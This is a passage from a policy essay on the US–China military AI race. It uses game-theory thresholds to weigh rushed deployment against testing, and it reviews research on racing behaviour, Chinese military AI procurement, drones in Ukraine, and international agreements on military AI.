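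The game leaves out harm that both countries would suffer, such as a war their automated systems start by accident. If the risk of such harm lowers the result of both rushing from 2 to 1.5, a country facing a reckless rival should validate once q is above 1/6. But if the rival validates, the country will still be tempted to rush until q reaches 1/4.

Racing may also raise q over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that faster development leaves less time to study how to make each generation of AI safe, and that fierce competition moves people and computing power from safety research to capabilities.

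The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) suggests another way to think about the trade-off by treating risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. If fielding AI quickly reduced the threat from a rival by 20% but made a country's own forces 50% more vulnerable, and the consequences stayed the same, the risk would rise by 20% (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2). The federation also warns that waiting for definitive evidence may itself be risky.

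### How people behave when they fall behind

Leaders may not do this arithmetic. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers in a game about an AI race. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which advanced them one step, or unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half steps and paid more. Players who won or tied the race could suffer a setback. The chance of one rose with how often they had chosen the unsafe option, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

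The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. The other player did seem to matter, as people chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind and after their opponent had chosen it.

Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on them. The volunteers also risked small sums of their own money, whereas a defence minister has advisers and risks other people's lives. Still, the results suggest that a race can make people stop paying attention to q. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of a similar problem at a much larger scale, in which officials accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI because falling behind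 seems worse.

### What is known about China's attitude to risk

In NSPM-11, the White House stated that competitors use military and intelligence AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". It named no country and gave no examples, but it told the intelligence agencies to prioritize studying foreign AI, including how other governments regulate it. It also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that.

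Chinese military writing suggests more worry than the White House statement implies. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) examined 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 on obstacles to military AI. Members of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) or its academies wrote 20 of them, and engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16. Many of the writers thought AI was too fragile and too hard to explain or control. They feared it could kill civilians, attack friendly forces or start a war, and that soldiers would not use systems they didn't trust.

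The Chinese writers also worried about testing. They thought it impossible to test an autonomous weapon in every situation, complained about the cost, and said China lacked standards for such tests. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data, and its exercises are less intense than real fighting. Some of its military data was still on paper. Most of the writers believed the United States was ahead.

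These articles show what some Chinese experts think, but they do not establish what commanders will do. Bresnick does not claim that the writers have any influence, and notes that many could not have known about secret projects and that censorship may have removed some opinions. The writers also wanted China to develop military AI despite the dangers. If China's testing is as weak as they say, China could field unreliable systems without meaning to take a large risk, because nobody had measured the risk.

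Newer evidence shows that the PLA is trying to move fast. For *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul collected more than 9,000 requests for AI-related goods and services that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many had deadlines of only three to six months, and most had small budgets. The requests included decision aids, ship tracking and deepfakes, but none was for a major weapon. Probasco and colleagues think many were for experiments and prototypes. They could not tell which products worked or whether the PLA adopted them.

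The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a request for a system that would use DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to help control groups of unmanned vehicles. China displayed autonomous combat aircraft and underwater drones at its military parade in September 2025, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese papers, patents and purchasing records and found an effort that resembles the American one, but could not establish whether all the products existed. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* concludes that outsiders can't accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI.

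Some observers expect China to be reckless. An article in Foreign Affairs (2023) argued that Beijing had invited disaster before by rushing technological progress and might do so again with AI. CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* summarises Bresnick's view that China increasingly engages in risky military activities and is reluctant to manage crises with the United States responsibly. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA wants AI decision aids partly because it distrusts its own officers' judgement. That motive is worrying because officers with poor judgement are also less likely to notice when the system is wrong.

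There is good evidence that China is experimenting quickly with AI, but little evidence that it will depend on unreliable AI in its most important systems. A prototype that a company delivers in six months may spend years in testing or never enter service. The Pentagon itself wants new models within 30 days of release, so it has little basis for treating China's quick purchases of prototypes as proof of recklessness.

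Chinese doctrine gives the United States a reason to test its AI systems more. Probasco and colleagues describe how the PLA plans to paralyse an enemy by striking the key points in its networks, such as sensors, communications and command systems, and wants AI to help find the weak ones. An American system with undiscovered flaws would be a good target for such an attack. If China fields unreliable AI, the United States can likewise look for ways to make it fail, and the researchers recommend investing in deception and in ways to defeat Chinese sensors.

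Chinese officials can also make the race argument about the United States, with evidence that is easier to find. Hegseth has said publicly that slowness is a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Fudan University's analysis of NSPM-11, *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), appeared 19 days after Trump signed the memorandum and describes it as an instruction to adopt AI faster. In an earlier study, CSET found that Chinese experts often cite the gap with the United States as a reason to speed up, and was unsure whether China would reciprocate American restraint.

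### Russia and Ukraine

Russia has fielded robots before they were ready. In 2018 a Russian military research institute reported that the Uran-9, a robotic combat vehicle Russia had sent to Syria, had lost contact with its operators 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. The Uran-9 was remotely controlled, so AI was not to blame, but the case shows that a country can take this kind of risk and gain so little that its rivals have no reason to copy it.

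The war in Ukraine has pushed both sides towards more autonomy. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for targets and choose them by itself. Ukraine is developing similar abilities to get around jamming. Both armies accept many failures in cheap drones, more because of the harm from waiting than because of what the other side is willing to risk. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how either would treat an early-warning system.

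### Racing to cut corners

Paul Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that countries were not in an AI arms race in the usual sense. In an arms race, rivals increase their military spending unusually fast in response to each other, and AI was still a small part of defence budgets. He was more worried about a race to cut corners on safety, in which each country shortens its tests for fear of falling behind, even if none spends more. If two countries both skip the same nine months of testing, neither gains an advantage and both end up with less reliable weapons, which takes each of them from 3 to 2 in the game above.

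Budgets have grown since 2021, so Scharre's point about spending is weaker now. His warning about safety has become more relevant, because Hegseth has since listed testing among the obstacles to remove.

Leicht argues in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that talk of a security race can help create one. Defence contractors gain from the idea, as do AI companies that want the government to protect them from new competitors. Some safety advocates use it too, because politicians listen to arguments about security. Others then plan for the race they expect. Leicht thinks that moving the competition from commerce to the military would make everyone more likely to cut corners, while secrecy would make it harder for outside experts to object. Khlaaf and Myers West also regard the race as a self-fulfilling prophecy. These arguments are plausible, but they don't show that the rivalry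 is imaginary, since the PLA is buying AI to counter American ships and satellites.

The usual reply to calls for restraint is that nobody can verify it. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether an army tested its software for a year or a week, so a government that promised to test thoroughly could cheat with little risk of discovery. A drone that needs a person's permission to fire looks exactly like one that doesn't, and its owner could remove the requirement overnight with a software update.

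This is a serious objection to a treaty that limits what countries may field, but a much weaker one to testing one's own systems. If q is above 1/3, a country does better by validating even when it knows its rival is cheating, so it doesn't need to verify what the rival does. If q is below 1/4, it does better by rushing even against an honest rival, and verification would help only as part of an enforceable agreement. The choice depends on trust alone only in the narrow range between 1/4 and 1/3.

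Countries can also show rivals some evidence of their own caution. Chinese officials can read much of what the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, publishes, as well as news of the cuts to its staff. If they are unsure whether the United States will validate its AI, the cuts probably add to their doubts.

### What governments have agreed

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. They agreed to give military AI systems well-defined uses, to test them rigorously for those uses throughout their life cycles, and to train people to guard against automation bias. Under the declaration, they should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding, sets no failure rates and has no inspectors. China and Russia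 have not endorsed it.

A separate series of summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague in 2023, where both the United States and China supported a modest call to action. In Seoul the next year, the United States endorsed a more detailed plan and China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons, risk assessments and thorough testing. Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China declined. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries.

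His description is accurate for some promises a country might make, such as never to field a certain kind of weapon. It doesn't fit testing, because a country that tests its target recogniser gets a better one whether or not anyone else has signed.

Direct talks between Washington and Beijing have produced less. The two governments discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bresnick suggests that the two governments also discuss standards for testing military AI, but doubts that they could reach a binding agreement. A commentary in China-US Focus calls on both countries to work together to prevent a loss of control over military AI.

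Some useful agreements would not require anyone to inspect software. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* looks at rules for what might start an AI-related military crisis and for how governments respond to one. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for warships that met at sea. A captain could see whether the other ship kept its distance, without knowing anything about its equipment. Similar rules could govern how close autonomous boats may come to another country's ships, and whom to call if one misbehaves.

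Rivals might also trade knowledge for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue a risky technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both keep to the agreement because each would lose by breaking it. But when the rewards for being ahead are high, this works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too small nor too large. The United States and China may be too close in AI for such a bargain, and in 2026 each was trying to keep its best technology from the other.

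The widest negotiations are at the United Nations. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at an arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported the decision in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to write a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

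The Geneva talks are about weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention, so the rules would probably not cover software such as Maven, which only recommends targets. The drafters will have to decide whether to require testing against a simulated enemy. The Pentagon's directive already requires this, so the United States could accept the requirement without changing its policy, unless it weakens the directive first.
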